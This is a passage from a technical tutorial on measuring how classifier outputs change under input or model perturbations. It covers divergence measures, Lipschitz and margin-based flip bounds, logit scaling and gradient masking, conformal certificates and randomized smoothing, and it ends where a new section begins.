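KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of its arguments, so papers need to state the order they use, as *VERPO* (2026) does. If q gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under p, KL(p‖q) is infinite. Softmax never returns zero in exact arithmetic, but a computer can round a tiny probability down to zero. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing p and q with their average. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.693.

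Hellinger distance is also symmetric, and it gives more weight than total variation to changes in small probabilities. With two classes, changing the probability of one from 0 to 0.01 gives a total variation of 0.01 and a Hellinger distance of 0.071. Changing it from 0.50 to 0.51 gives the same total variation but a Hellinger distance of only 0.007. Some papers, including *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026), leave out the factor of ½, which makes every value √2 times larger.

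These formulas apply whether the input or the model changed, and whether or not the top two classes swapped places. Checking for a swap requires separately comparing the change with the margin.

### Local and global sensitivity

With derivatives, we can estimate how far the scores will move without running the classifier on every perturbed input. The Jacobian of a function is the table of its partial derivatives, with one entry for each pair of an output and an input. For softmax, the derivative of pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own logit zᵢ and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to another logit zⱼ. Raising the sport logit by 0.1 therefore raises the probability of sport by about 0.1 × 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.024, and lowers the probability of politics by about 0.020 and of business by about 0.004.

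The Jacobian describes sensitivity only near a given point, because its entries change from point to point. Its norm, also called the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a tiny change in the input. The global Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the local constants over all points, so it bounds the effect of changes of any size.

The global Lipschitz constant of softmax is ½. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves this for every Lp norm, the family that includes L1, L2 and L∞, as long as the same norm is used for the logits and the probabilities. Under the L1 norm, the norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values. Column i of the softmax Jacobian has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal, and the absolute values of its other entries also sum to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The total, 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), is at most ½, with equality when pᵢ = ½. The Jacobian is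 symmetric, so its row sums, which determine the L∞ norm, have the same bound. A standard inequality then extends the result to the norms in between.

Many earlier papers assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax, which is safe but loose, and one claimed ¼, which is too small. If two classes each have probability 0.5, raising one logit by a small amount and lowering the other by the same amount changes each probability by about half that amount.

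For the stadium article, the L1 length of the displacement is 0.6, so the probabilities can change by at most 0.3 in total and the total variation can't exceed 0.15. The actual total variation was 0.137, close to the bound because the probability of sport was near ½. At a probability of 0.99, the local constant is only 0.02, so the global bound would be far too loose. Nair found that the ratio of probability change to logit change also varies in real networks. It stayed well below ½ when he perturbed the logits of an image classifier, but reached 0.4999 for one of the softmax steps inside the language model GPT-2.

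Softmax is only the last step of a classifier. A change to the input first passes through the rest of the network, so the Jacobian of the whole classifier is the product of the softmax Jacobian and the network's Jacobian, which is usually much harder to bound. For a change to the model, derivatives with respect to the weights can describe the effect of small rounding errors, but they don't help much when an engineer deletes six layers. It is simpler to run both versions of the model and record Δ on each input.

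### Why KL and total variation grow differently

Suppose a perturbation changes each probability from pᵢ to pᵢ + eᵢ. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute values of the eᵢ, so halving every change halves it. KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = −Σ pᵢ log(1 + eᵢ/pᵢ) ≈ −Σ eᵢ + ½ Σ eᵢ²/pᵢ

The approximation uses log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2 for small x. The first sum is zero, because both sets of probabilities add up to one and any gain by one class is a loss for the others. Only the squared terms remain, so halving every change divides KL by four. Shrinking the stadium article's displacement shows both patterns:

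| Displacement | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, +0.3, 0) | 0.137 | 0.0404 |
| (−0.15, +0.15, 0) | 0.068 | 0.0100 |
| (−0.03, +0.03, 0) | 0.013 | 0.0004 |

In terms of logits, *VERPO* shows that KL is approximately half the variance of the entries of Δ, with each class weighted by its probability. For the full displacement this gives 0.0392, close to the exact 0.0404. Adding the same constant to every logit has no effect because the variance is zero, and even a large change in the logit of a very improbable class has little effect. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (2026) proves that, for displacements of any size, KL is at most a quarter of the squared L2 norm of Δ. This bound is 0.045 here.

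KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which average some function f of the ratio between two probabilities. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) explains that an f-divergence grows with the square of a small change, as KL does, if f has a positive second derivative where the ratio equals 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance both meet this condition, and for small changes each is about a quarter of KL. Total variation doesn't meet it, because its f is an absolute value with a corner at that point. Total variation grows in proportion to the change, and so does Hellinger distance when it isn't squared.

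Small KL values are easy to misread as negligible because KL is roughly proportional to the square of a small shift in probability, so reducing KL a hundredfold reduces the shift only tenfold. For two evenly matched classes, a KL of 0.0001 corresponds to a shift of 0.7 percentage points, which could flip the label of an input close to the boundary.

It also means that the KL of a whole change can be greater than the sum of the KL values of its steps. In the example, the first half of the displacement has a KL of 0.0100 and the second half 0.0103, but the whole displacement has 0.0404. Total variation and Hellinger distance satisfy the triangle inequality, as *Data Assimilation* (2015) notes, so the distance from start to finish is never more than the sum of the steps. An engineer who measures the effect of quantization and then the further effect of a new serving engine can add the two total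 variations to get an upper limit on the combined effect.

The same expansion also applies to changes in the input. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) approximates the KL caused by a small input change v as ½vᵀF(x)v, where the matrix F(x) is computed from the gradients of the log-probabilities. The largest eigenvalue of F(x) measures how fast KL grows in the most sensitive direction. It describes the worst case among tiny changes of equal length and may not predict the effect of larger changes well.

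### The scale of the logits

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an input a logit gap of 2, and a perturbation reduces the gap to 1. An engineer then multiplies all the logits by five (equivalent to using a temperature of 0.2) and applies the same perturbation.

| | Original logits | Logits multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 2 to 1 | 10 to 5 |
| Top probability | 0.88 to 0.73 | 0.99995 to 0.993 |
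| Total variation | 0.150 | 0.0066 |
| KL divergence | 0.067 | 0.0064 |
| Label | Unchanged | Unchanged |

After rescaling, the logits move five times as far and the probabilities about 1/23 as far, so the classifier has become more sensitive as measured by logits but more stable as measured by probabilities. Rescaling never changes a label, so the flip rate is unchanged for every perturbation at every budget.

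The probabilities move less because softmax saturates. Once one class has nearly all the probability, further changes in the logits have hardly any effect on it. Near the decision boundary, scaling up the logits makes both the logits and the probabilities move further. If a perturbation moves the gap between the logits from 0.2 to −0.2, the probability of the first class falls from 0.55 to 0.45. With the logits multiplied by five, it falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Whether the average change in probability over a test set rises or falls depends on how many inputs are close to the boundary.

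For the same reason, multiplying the logits by five increases global sensitivity but reduces local sensitivity at the input with a gap of 2. Measured against the original logits, Nair's constant rises from ½ to 2.5, while the local constant falls from 0.21 to 0.0005.

A raw logit change can't show which of two models is more stable, because one model's logits may be larger overall. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, removes this difference in scale by dividing the change in a score by the score itself. But adding a constant to all the logits still changes the result.

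Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, remove both effects by dividing the lead of one class's logit over the highest other logit by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits, which requires at least three classes. They use the negative of this ratio as an attack objective, but the ratio also works as a measure. For the stadium article, it falls from 0.5/2.0 = 0.25 to −0.1/1.8 = −0.06, and the negative sign means that sport no longer has the highest logit.

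Before comparing probabilities, an evaluator can calibrate both models on the same held-out data. This makes sense for two independently trained classifiers, but it can be misleading when a compressed model will replace the original in software with a fixed confidence threshold. In that case, a change of scale would be a real effect of compression, and calibrating each model separately would hide it.

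Even on a common scale, a margin doesn't measure robustness by itself. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacked images. The ordinary version classified 94.5% of clean images correctly, but no attacked ones. The version trained on attacked images classified 74.0% of clean images and 41.5% of attacked ones correctly, yet its logit margins were smaller on average. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) offers the explanation that training on attacked images shrinks the margins but shrinks the logits' gradients much more, so closing even a small margin can take a larger change to the input.

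### Robustness that comes from saturation

Saturated probabilities hide differences between logits. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways, and a network classified each version as a radio with a reported confidence of 1. The logits were vastly different, but any measure based on those rounded confidences would be the same for all three versions. In 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit gap exceeds about 17.

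Saturation can also cause gradient masking, which makes the measured worst-case flip rate too low. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class. When that probability is close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) reports that over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero in a network that had seemed robust for this reason. Croce and Hein found a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where PGD barely worked on the original logits but became much more effective when they divided the logits by a constant.

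Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced the effect deliberately in a classifier of film reviews. They rescaled its logits to raise its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%, which changed no labels. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%. The attack selects words partly by their effect on the predicted probability, which barely changed in the rescaled model. When they ran the attack on a recalibrated copy and gave the resulting texts to the overconfident model, its accuracy fell back to 20.5%. The rescaling had only kept the attack from finding inputs that the model misclassified.

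The same thing can happen by accident. Some of the training methods that Raina and colleagues tested normalize the gradients, which made the models extremely confident. One such model was 61.1% accurate under the attack, but only 23.1% accurate after recalibration. Extreme underconfidence also made a model look more robust than it was, though by less. When its average confidence was pushed down to almost exactly 50%, its accuracy under attack was 25.2%, and ordinary recalibration didn't lower it. Searching for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered it to 20.9%.

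They recommend temperature scaling in every robustness evaluation, which seems right because it takes little computation. Attacks that use only hard labels provide another check, because rescaling the logits doesn't affect them. Rescaling doesn't change flip rates under random noise either, since the experimenter only counts labels.

Probabilities can still be informative within a single confident model. *The Analysis of the Expected Change in the Classification Probability* (Yang, Liu and Bilgic, 2023) estimated the average change in the predicted class's probability under small perturbations of an image. This separated robust predictions from fragile ones even when the model was highly confident in all of them. The measure is useful for ranking inputs, but comparisons between models would again depend on the scale of their logits.

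### Three changes to a two-class output

With two classes, the probability of one determines that of the other, so the measures can't differ much. They still don't determine whether the label flips. The table reports values for class A, which has the higher probability before each change.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class A | 0.99 to 0.60 | 0.505 to 0.495 | 0.60 to 0.40 |
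| Label flip? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change in the highest probability | −0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.459 | 0.0002 | 0.081 |
| Change in the logit gap | −4.19 | −0.04 | −0.81 |

Every measure of score change in the table is largest in the first case, the only one without a flip. A guard model that lowered its probability that a message was safe from 99% to 60% would still let the message through. In the second case, the scores barely changed, but the two classes were so close that the label flipped anyway. Total variation is 39 times larger in the first case than in the second, and KL is about 2,300 times larger, so an average of KL over the two would come almost entirely from the input whose label stayed the same.

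A monitor that tracks only top-class confidence would miss the substantial change in the third case, because the classifier has 60% confidence before and after, but in opposite answers. It would also miss the smaller change in the second case, where the label flips but the highest probability is 0.505 both times. To detect such changes, the monitor has to track the probability of the original class, which falls by 0.20 in the third case, or compare the full soft outputs.

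The order of the arguments in KL matters only in the first case. Reversing it raises the value from 0.459 to 1.175, because the average then weights the class whose probability rose fortyfold by 0.40 instead of 0.01. In the other two cases the classes swap probabilities, so KL is the same in both directions.

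## How the margin decides whether a change in scores changes the label

The margin measures the top class's lead. A label flips when the scores change enough, and in the right direction, to cancel that lead. This is why the drop from 0.505 to 0.495 flipped the label although the much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.60 did not. Two short proofs give the minimum change in logits and in probabilities that a flip requires.

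### The flip inequality

Let k be the class with the highest logit before the perturbation and j the class with the highest logit after it. Before the perturbation, k leads every other class by at least the margin, so zₖ − zⱼ ≥ γ. Afterwards j has caught up, so zₖ + Δₖ ≤ zⱼ + Δⱼ. Rearranging the second inequality gives zₖ − zⱼ ≤ Δⱼ − Δₖ, and therefore

γ ≤ Δⱼ − Δₖ

In other words, the new class must gain at least γ on the old one. To express this in terms of the length of Δ, note that (a + b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) for any two numbers, because the right side minus the left is (a − b)². With a = |Δⱼ| and b = |Δₖ|,

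γ ≤ |Δⱼ| + |Δₖ| ≤ √2 · √(Δⱼ² + Δₖ²) ≤ √2‖Δ‖

If the label flips, the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement. Kalita and Singh prove this for altered images, but the proof uses only the two logit vectors, so the bound also holds when the input stays the same and quantizing the model changes the logits.

Bounding each of the two logit changes separately by ‖Δ‖ would give a factor of 2 instead of √2. The stadium article shows that no factor smaller than √2 is possible. Its logits are (2.0, 1.5, 0.0), so its margin is 0.5. The displacement (−0.25, +0.25, 0) makes the sport and politics logits both 1.75. Its length is 0.354, and √2 × 0.354 = 0.5, which equals the margin. The inequality is tight whenever only these two logits change, by equal amounts in opposite directions.

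It can also be very loose, because a constant added to every logit lengthens Δ but can't change the label. Subtracting the average entry of Δ from each entry first corrects for this, and the inequality still holds because Δⱼ − Δₖ doesn't change.

### The Lipschitz certificate

So far the inequality needs the displacement itself, and anyone who has measured that can simply compare the two labels. It becomes more useful when something else limits the displacement in advance. Suppose the logits have Lipschitz constant L, with both inputs and logits measured in the L2 norm. An input change of length at most ε then moves the logits by at most Lε, so

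γ > √2 · L · ε means that no perturbation within the budget flips the label

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this certificate. Dividing the margin γ by √2 · L gives the certified radius, the distance within which a perturbation cannot change the label.

The factor is 2^((p−1)/p) for the Lp norm. It is 2 under L∞, because the top logit can fall by the full length of the displacement while another rises by the same amount, and 1 under L1, because the two changes together can't exceed that length. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives a construction that reaches the bound in each case, so the bound can't be improved without more information about the network.

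A large margin guarantees little unless L is also small. A classifier with a margin of 0.5 and L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.354, while one with a margin of 5 and L = 100 has a radius of only 0.035. Multiplying all the logits by five multiplies both γ and L by five, so the radius does not change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to have a known L, also warns that a network with L = 1 can have margins so small that its certificates are correct but close to zero, unless its training rewards larger margins.

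Kalita and Singh point out that bounding the chance of a flip by 2Lε/γ, or by 1 if that is smaller, adds nothing to the ordinary certificate. When γ is at most 2Lε, the bound equals 1, and when γ is larger, the certificate already guarantees that there is no flip.

### The same condition for probabilities

Let p be the probabilities before the perturbation and q those after it, and let k and j be the old and new top classes as before. The old top class led j by at least the probability margin δ, and now qⱼ ≥ qₖ. Adding qⱼ − qₖ, which is at least zero, to pₖ − pⱼ gives

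δ ≤ pₖ − pⱼ ≤ (pₖ − qₖ) + (qⱼ − pⱼ)

The first bracket is the probability the old class lost, and the second is the probability the new class gained. Total variation is the sum of all the losses, which equals the sum of all the gains, so neither bracket can exceed it. A flip therefore requires a total variation of at least δ/2. Felicio proves this lemma for compressed language models, where the label is the next word the model would choose.

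The lemma is tight when probability moves only from the old top class to the runner-up. By Pinsker's inequality, KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation, so the lemma also implies that a flip requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/2. For the stadium article this minimum is 0.026, and the flip from sport to politics had a KL divergence of 0.040.

That article's label can flip only if √2‖Δ‖ is at least 0.5 and total variation is at least 0.113. The table applies both conditions to four displacements of the article.

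| Displacement (sport, politics, business) | √2‖Δ‖ | Total variation | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, +0.2, 0) | 0.40 | 0.091 | No |
| (−0.3, +0.3, 0) | 0.60 | 0.137 | Yes |
| (+1.5, −0.5, 0) | 2.24 | 0.325 | No |
| (0, 0, −3) | 4.24 | 0.074 | No |

The displacement (−0.2, +0.2, 0) fails both conditions, and either failure rules out a flip. The displacement (+1.5, −0.5, 0) easily meets both but doesn't change the label, because it increases sport's lead. Both conditions are necessary for a flip, but neither is sufficient, because they depend on how far the scores move and not on the direction.

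Either condition can rule out a flip that the other permits, so an engineer who has both the logit displacement and the total variation should check both conditions. With the displacement (0, 0, −3), the business logit falls far enough for the logit condition to permit a flip, but business had little probability to lose, so the total variation is too small for one. The opposite happens if the top class has a probability of 0.4, sixty others have 0.01 each, and the top logit falls by 1. The total variation is then 0.203, above the required 0.195, but the logit condition rules out a flip because √2 × 1 is far below the logit margin of 3.69.

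### What an average change guarantees

Reports usually give the average total variation over a test set, without a value for each input. Felicio turns the lemma into a bound for this case. Choose any threshold h between 0 and 1, and assume the worst about every input whose probability margin is below h, namely that it flips. The other inputs can flip only if their total variation is at least h/2. By Markov's inequality, the fraction with such a large value is at most the average divided by h/2. So

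flip rate ≤ (fraction of inputs with δ < h) + 2 × (average total variation)/h

Suppose that the probability margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the average total variation is 0.01. The best choice of h is about 0.14, which gives a bound of 28%. This is a weak guarantee for such a small average change, but a perturbation with the same average could bring 20% of all inputs to the point of flipping. It would move each of the most fragile inputs by half its margin and leave the others unchanged.

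Real compression doesn't concentrate its effect like that. In Felicio's measurements, flip rates were a median of 16% of the bound. The lemma held at all 2.76 million flipped word choices, but because it is a theorem, this mainly confirms that the software recorded the probabilities correctly.

### The density of margins near zero

A typical flip rate, as opposed to a guaranteed maximum, depends on how many inputs have margins close to zero. Write D = Δ₁ − Δ₂ for the change in the gap between the top class and the runner-up. These two classes swap places when D is negative and larger in size than the margin. Let ρ(0) be the density of logit margins at zero, which one can estimate by taking the fraction of inputs with margins below some small value and dividing it by that value. Then

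flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (average of |D|) / 2

To see why, suppose that the gap changes by the same amount s on every input, upwards on half of them and downwards on the rest. Only inputs with a margin below s can flip, and these make up about ρ(0) × s of the total. Half of them move towards the boundary, so about ρ(0) × s/2 of all inputs flip. If s varies, averaging over its values gives the formula.

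For example, suppose 400 of 10,000 inputs have a logit margin below 0.2. The density is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 per unit of logit. If quantization changes the gap by 0.05 on average, the predicted flip rate is 0.2 × 0.05/2 = 0.5%, or 50 inputs. Doubling all the logits would halve the density and double the average change, so the predicted flip rate would stay the same.

The formula rests on four assumptions, and Felicio checked them on compressed and otherwise perturbed copies of open language models:

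- **The change is small compared with the spread of margins.** Otherwise the density isn't constant over the relevant range. It fell away from zero for every model and text collection tested, so the formula tends to overcount swaps between the top two words.
- **Increases and decreases are equally likely.** Among word choices with small margins, the median share of decreases was 50.4%, and no compression method departed from this balance. An adversary would violate the assumption completely. If every gap in the example shrank by 0.05, the factor of ½ would disappear and about 100 inputs would flip.
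- **The size of the change doesn't depend on the margin.** If fragile inputs move more than the others, an average over all inputs gives too low a prediction. Felicio therefore averaged only over word choices with a logit margin below 1. In Kalita and Singh's convolutional image networks, the correlation between margin and displacement was close to zero (−0.02).
- **Only the runner-up can overtake.** In Felicio's data, swaps between the top two words made up a median of 87% of flips, and 92% for the smallest changes. A lower-ranked word overtook the leader in the rest.

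Across five collections of text, the median ratio of observed to predicted flips ranged from 0.93 to 1.09. This is impressive for a formula with no fitted constant, but it is partly luck, because the falling density makes the prediction too high, the lower-ranked words make it too low, and the two errors partly cancel. The formula also needs precise logits. Rounding to bf16 leaves no margins between zero and the first rounding step, and the estimated density came out negative for 50 of 54 combinations of model and text, so Felicio had to recompute the last layer in 32-bit precision.

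None of this identifies which inputs will flip or implies that divergence alone determines the flip rate. How closely flips follow total variation or KL in practice has to be measured separately.

### An early observation from adversarial attacks

The idea that the distribution of logit gaps controls the flip rate predates the work on compression. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) measured how the accuracy lost to an attack grows with a small budget ε. They tested models ranging from linear classifiers to the largest image networks of the time, including a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. For PGD and a simpler, single-step gradient attack, the drop in accuracy grew as a power of ε with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3, which is roughly in proportion to ε.

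They explained it with the same kind of argument as above. For small ε, the attack shrinks the gap between the top two logits at a steady rate. If we replace each input's rate with the average over the data set, a simplification known in physics as "mean field", an input's label flips when its gap is below a constant times ε. The fraction of inputs with gaps that small grows in proportion to ε, as long as the density of gaps at zero is neither zero nor infinite.

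To explain the finite density, they treated the logits as independent draws from one distribution. As the gap approaches zero, the density of the gap to the runner-up then approaches a positive constant, while the density of the gap to the third class shrinks to zero in proportion to the gap. Near ties with the runner-up are therefore much more common than near ties with any other class. In more than 95% of successful single-step attacks, the runner-up was the first class to catch up with the top class. An attack aimed at the least likely class gave exponents of about 2, so it was much less effective at tiny budgets.

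They acknowledge that the logits of a trained network aren't independent, and the predicted exponents for lower-ranked classes didn't match well. Their attacks also give only lower bounds on the worst case. Still, their central point has held up that at small budgets, many flips come from inputs whose top two scores were nearly tied to begin with.

Increasing the margins wasn't a reliable defence. Cubuk and colleagues trained networks to be more confident, which made small margins rarer and improved accuracy against attacks that use the network's own gradients, but did not significantly improve it against attacks prepared on another network. This could be because saturated probabilities hid the gradient, or because an increase in L offset the larger margins.

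### A threshold learned from unlabelled data

For most large networks, nobody knows a Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful. In their October 2026 preprint, Kalita and Singh instead measure how far logits typically move under a fixed list of perturbations, then trust any input whose margin is larger than almost all of those movements. Their method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use a sample of past cases to give a guarantee about the next one.

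The procedure uses n calibration images, which need no labels. It applies every perturbation on the list to each image and records R, which is √2 times the length of the image's largest logit displacement. By the flip inequality, if an image's margin exceeds its R, none of the listed perturbations can change its predicted label.

Next, one chooses an error level β and sorts the n values of R. The threshold is the m-th smallest of these values, where m is (n + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. With 1,000 images and β = 0.05, it is the 951st smallest. A new image receives the certificate if its margin is above the threshold. Checking this takes one run of the classifier, because the new image is never perturbed.

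Suppose an image receives the certificate but one of the perturbations flips its label. Its margin is above the threshold, and by the flip inequality its R is at least as large as its margin, so its R is also above the threshold. If the image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its R is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 values, so the chance that it ranks above the 951st is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

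This statement is weaker than the word "certificate" suggests. It covers only the listed perturbations, here six mild ones such as a 2° rotation and JPEG compression, not every perturbation in a norm ball. It is also an average over calibration sets and images, so it guarantees nothing for any particular image.

β limits the fraction of all images that both receive the certificate and flip, not the fraction of certified images that flip. If 20% of images receive the certificate, a β of 5% would allow up to a quarter of them to flip.

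Kalita and Singh tested the method in 84 runs with seven pretrained networks on four image collections, using 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test images each time:

| β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | 0.00% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run exceeded its limit. At β = 0.05, about one certified image in a thousand flipped, far fewer than the guarantee allows. The method is conservative because it treats every displacement as pointing straight at the boundary and bases its threshold on the images that move most.

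This caution leaves many images without a certificate. At β = 0.05, the share certified ranged from 63.5% for transformer networks on STL-10, a collection of everyday photographs, to 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is uninformative in the CIFAR-10 case, because with only 1.2% of images certified, the fraction that are certified and flip would stay below 5% even if every certified image flipped.

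The absence of violations is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A stricter check is whether R itself exceeds the threshold too often. The excess was statistically notable in 6 of 84 runs, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

The same calibration data can give an upper limit on each image's flip probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. For a given perturbation, the limit is the fraction of calibration images for which √2 times the displacement is at least the new image's margin, plus a correction for the limited sample. Over all 84 runs, the corrected limit averaged 23.5%, and the observed flip rate did not exceed the limit in any of 5,040 groups of images with similar margins. However, the limits were about four to five times the actual flip rates.

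Both versions depend on the new images resembling the calibration images. If the inputs change after calibration (distribution shift), the guarantee no longer applies, because the logits may move further than before and the threshold may be too low. In a test that applied a threshold from clean CIFAR-10 photographs to corrupted ones, the practical failure was that only 0.02% to 0.8% of the corrupted images received a certificate, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of clean images in the same runs. None of the certified images flipped, but so few were certified that this is little reassurance. Recalibrating on unlabelled images from the new source would restore the guarantee, but someone would first have to notice the shift.

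### How far the distribution can change

A separate line of research, called robustness quantification, considers changes to the probability distribution that a model learned, rather than to the input or the weights. It does so because the learned distribution is never quite right, since the training data were limited or the world has changed since. *Robustness quantification* (2025) defines the robustness of a prediction as the smallest change to the distribution that could alter the prediction. This version requires a generative model, which assigns probabilities to inputs as well as classes, and most neural classifiers are not generative.

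Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, remove this restriction by choosing a different measure of distance between distributions. Moving from one distribution to another multiplies each probability by some factor, and their measure depends on the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest. For the runner-up to catch the top class, its factor must exceed that of the top class by at least p₁/p₂, the ratio of the top two probabilities. No change with a smaller ratio can alter the prediction, and one with exactly this ratio can produce a tie. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robustness of the prediction is

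r = (p₁ − p₂)/p₁

For the stadium article, p₁/p₂ is 1.65 and r is 0.39. Unlike δ, r doesn't change when the business logit rises from 0.0 to 1.5, because it depends only on the top two classes.

For a softmax classifier, p₂/p₁ equals e^(−γ), so r = 1 − e^(−γ). Because r increases with γ, the new metric ranks the predictions of any one model exactly as the logit margin does. The proof is similar to the one at the start of this section. Changing the logits by Δ multiplies each probability by a factor, and the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest is e^(max Δ − min Δ). The label can flip only if max Δ − min Δ is at least γ.

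The smallest change that ties the top two classes is γ/√2 in logit length, δ/2 in total variation and 1 − e^(−γ) on the new scale. For the stadium article, these distances are 0.354, 0.113 and 0.39.

None of the three measures how small a change to the input would produce that change in the output; L adds this in the Lipschitz certificate. An image with a high r can still lie very close to a decision boundary. Lassance and De Bock state that their metric differs from adversarial robustness, warn that it may favour overconfident models, and recommend calibrating first. Temperature scaling would change the values of r but not the ranking of one model's predictions by r, so it matters mainly when comparing r between models.

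They make that comparison on 15 collections of mostly tabular data. For each input, they switch from the model that was most accurate on held-out data to the second most accurate if the second model's prediction is sufficiently more robust. One version of this rule beat the first model alone on 11 of the 15 collections, and on 12 after they corrupted 5% of the training and held-out labels. Without the corruption, however, all 11 gains were below 0.2 percentage points. They also don't test the same rule with the highest probability or δ in place of r, so the experiments don't show that r is a better choice than either.

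## Guarantees for the label and guarantees for the score

A Lipschitz certificate needs a constant that nobody can compute tightly for most large networks, and the conformal threshold covers only a fixed list of perturbations. Randomized smoothing avoids both restrictions by building a new classifier around the old one. It can certify the new classifier's label against every perturbation up to a given L2 norm, and a variant can certify the new classifier's score.

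### Certifying a label by voting

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. To certify one image, they proceed as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run the original classifier on 100 such copies, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run the classifier on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
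3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true share of the votes. The chance that p is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If p is ½ or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate with the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If we know that the vote share is exactly 0.9, and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If we instead estimate the share from 100,000 copies, of which 90,000 vote for the candidate, the lower bound on the share is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius is about 0.55.

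The formula comes from the worst case when an adversary moves the image by a distance ε. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the image, and some votes may change. Many classifiers would give the candidate 90% of the votes around the original image. Cohen and colleagues show that, among these, the candidate loses votes fastest when the classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the adversary's shift. The candidate's vote share then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), which stays above ½ as long as ε is less than R.

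The flat boundary is the worst case here, not an approximation as it was when we used noise to estimate the distance to the nearest flip. The guarantee therefore also holds for curved boundaries. We can't prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the real classifier might have exactly this flat boundary.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier. A thin region of another class near the image contributes few votes, so the majority vote can be guaranteed not to change even when a perturbation into that region changes the original classifier's label. Software that relies on the certificate therefore has to use the majority vote for every prediction.

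### What the votes leave out

A noisy copy on which the classifier is 51% confident counts as much toward the vote as one on which it is 99% confident. Suppose two guard models each see many noisy copies of the same input. The first gives "safe" a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest. The second gives it 0.51 on 90% of them and 0.01 on the rest. Both get a vote share of 0.9 and a radius of 0.64. But their average probabilities of "safe" are 0.94 and 0.46, so averaging the probabilities instead of counting votes would change the second model's label to "unsafe".

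Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, found the same mismatch in real networks, where an image's certified radius had very little correlation with the network's confidence in its label. Some CIFAR-10 images had high confidence and a small radius, and many photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, had low confidence and a large radius.

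The alternative is to average the probabilities over the noisy copies, which Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, call soft smoothing, as opposed to the hard smoothing of votes. The same argument still works, because it only requires that each copy contribute a number between 0 and 1. If the smoothed confidence in a class is s, then after any perturbation of length at most ε it lies between

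Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + ε/σ)

For s = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a budget of 0.25 gives a range from 0.78 to 0.96, and a budget of 0.5 gives a range from 0.61 to 0.99.

Setting the lower end equal to a threshold t shows how large a perturbation the score can withstand before it might drop below t:

R(t) = σ(Φ⁻¹(s) − Φ⁻¹(t))

With t = ½, this is the radius for the label, 0.64. For the rule that publishes an article without review if its top probability is at least 0.8, the radius is only 0.22. With the same smoothed output, a desk filter that uses the label would have a guaranteed radius almost three times as large as the publishing rule's.

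### A tighter bound from the distribution of scores

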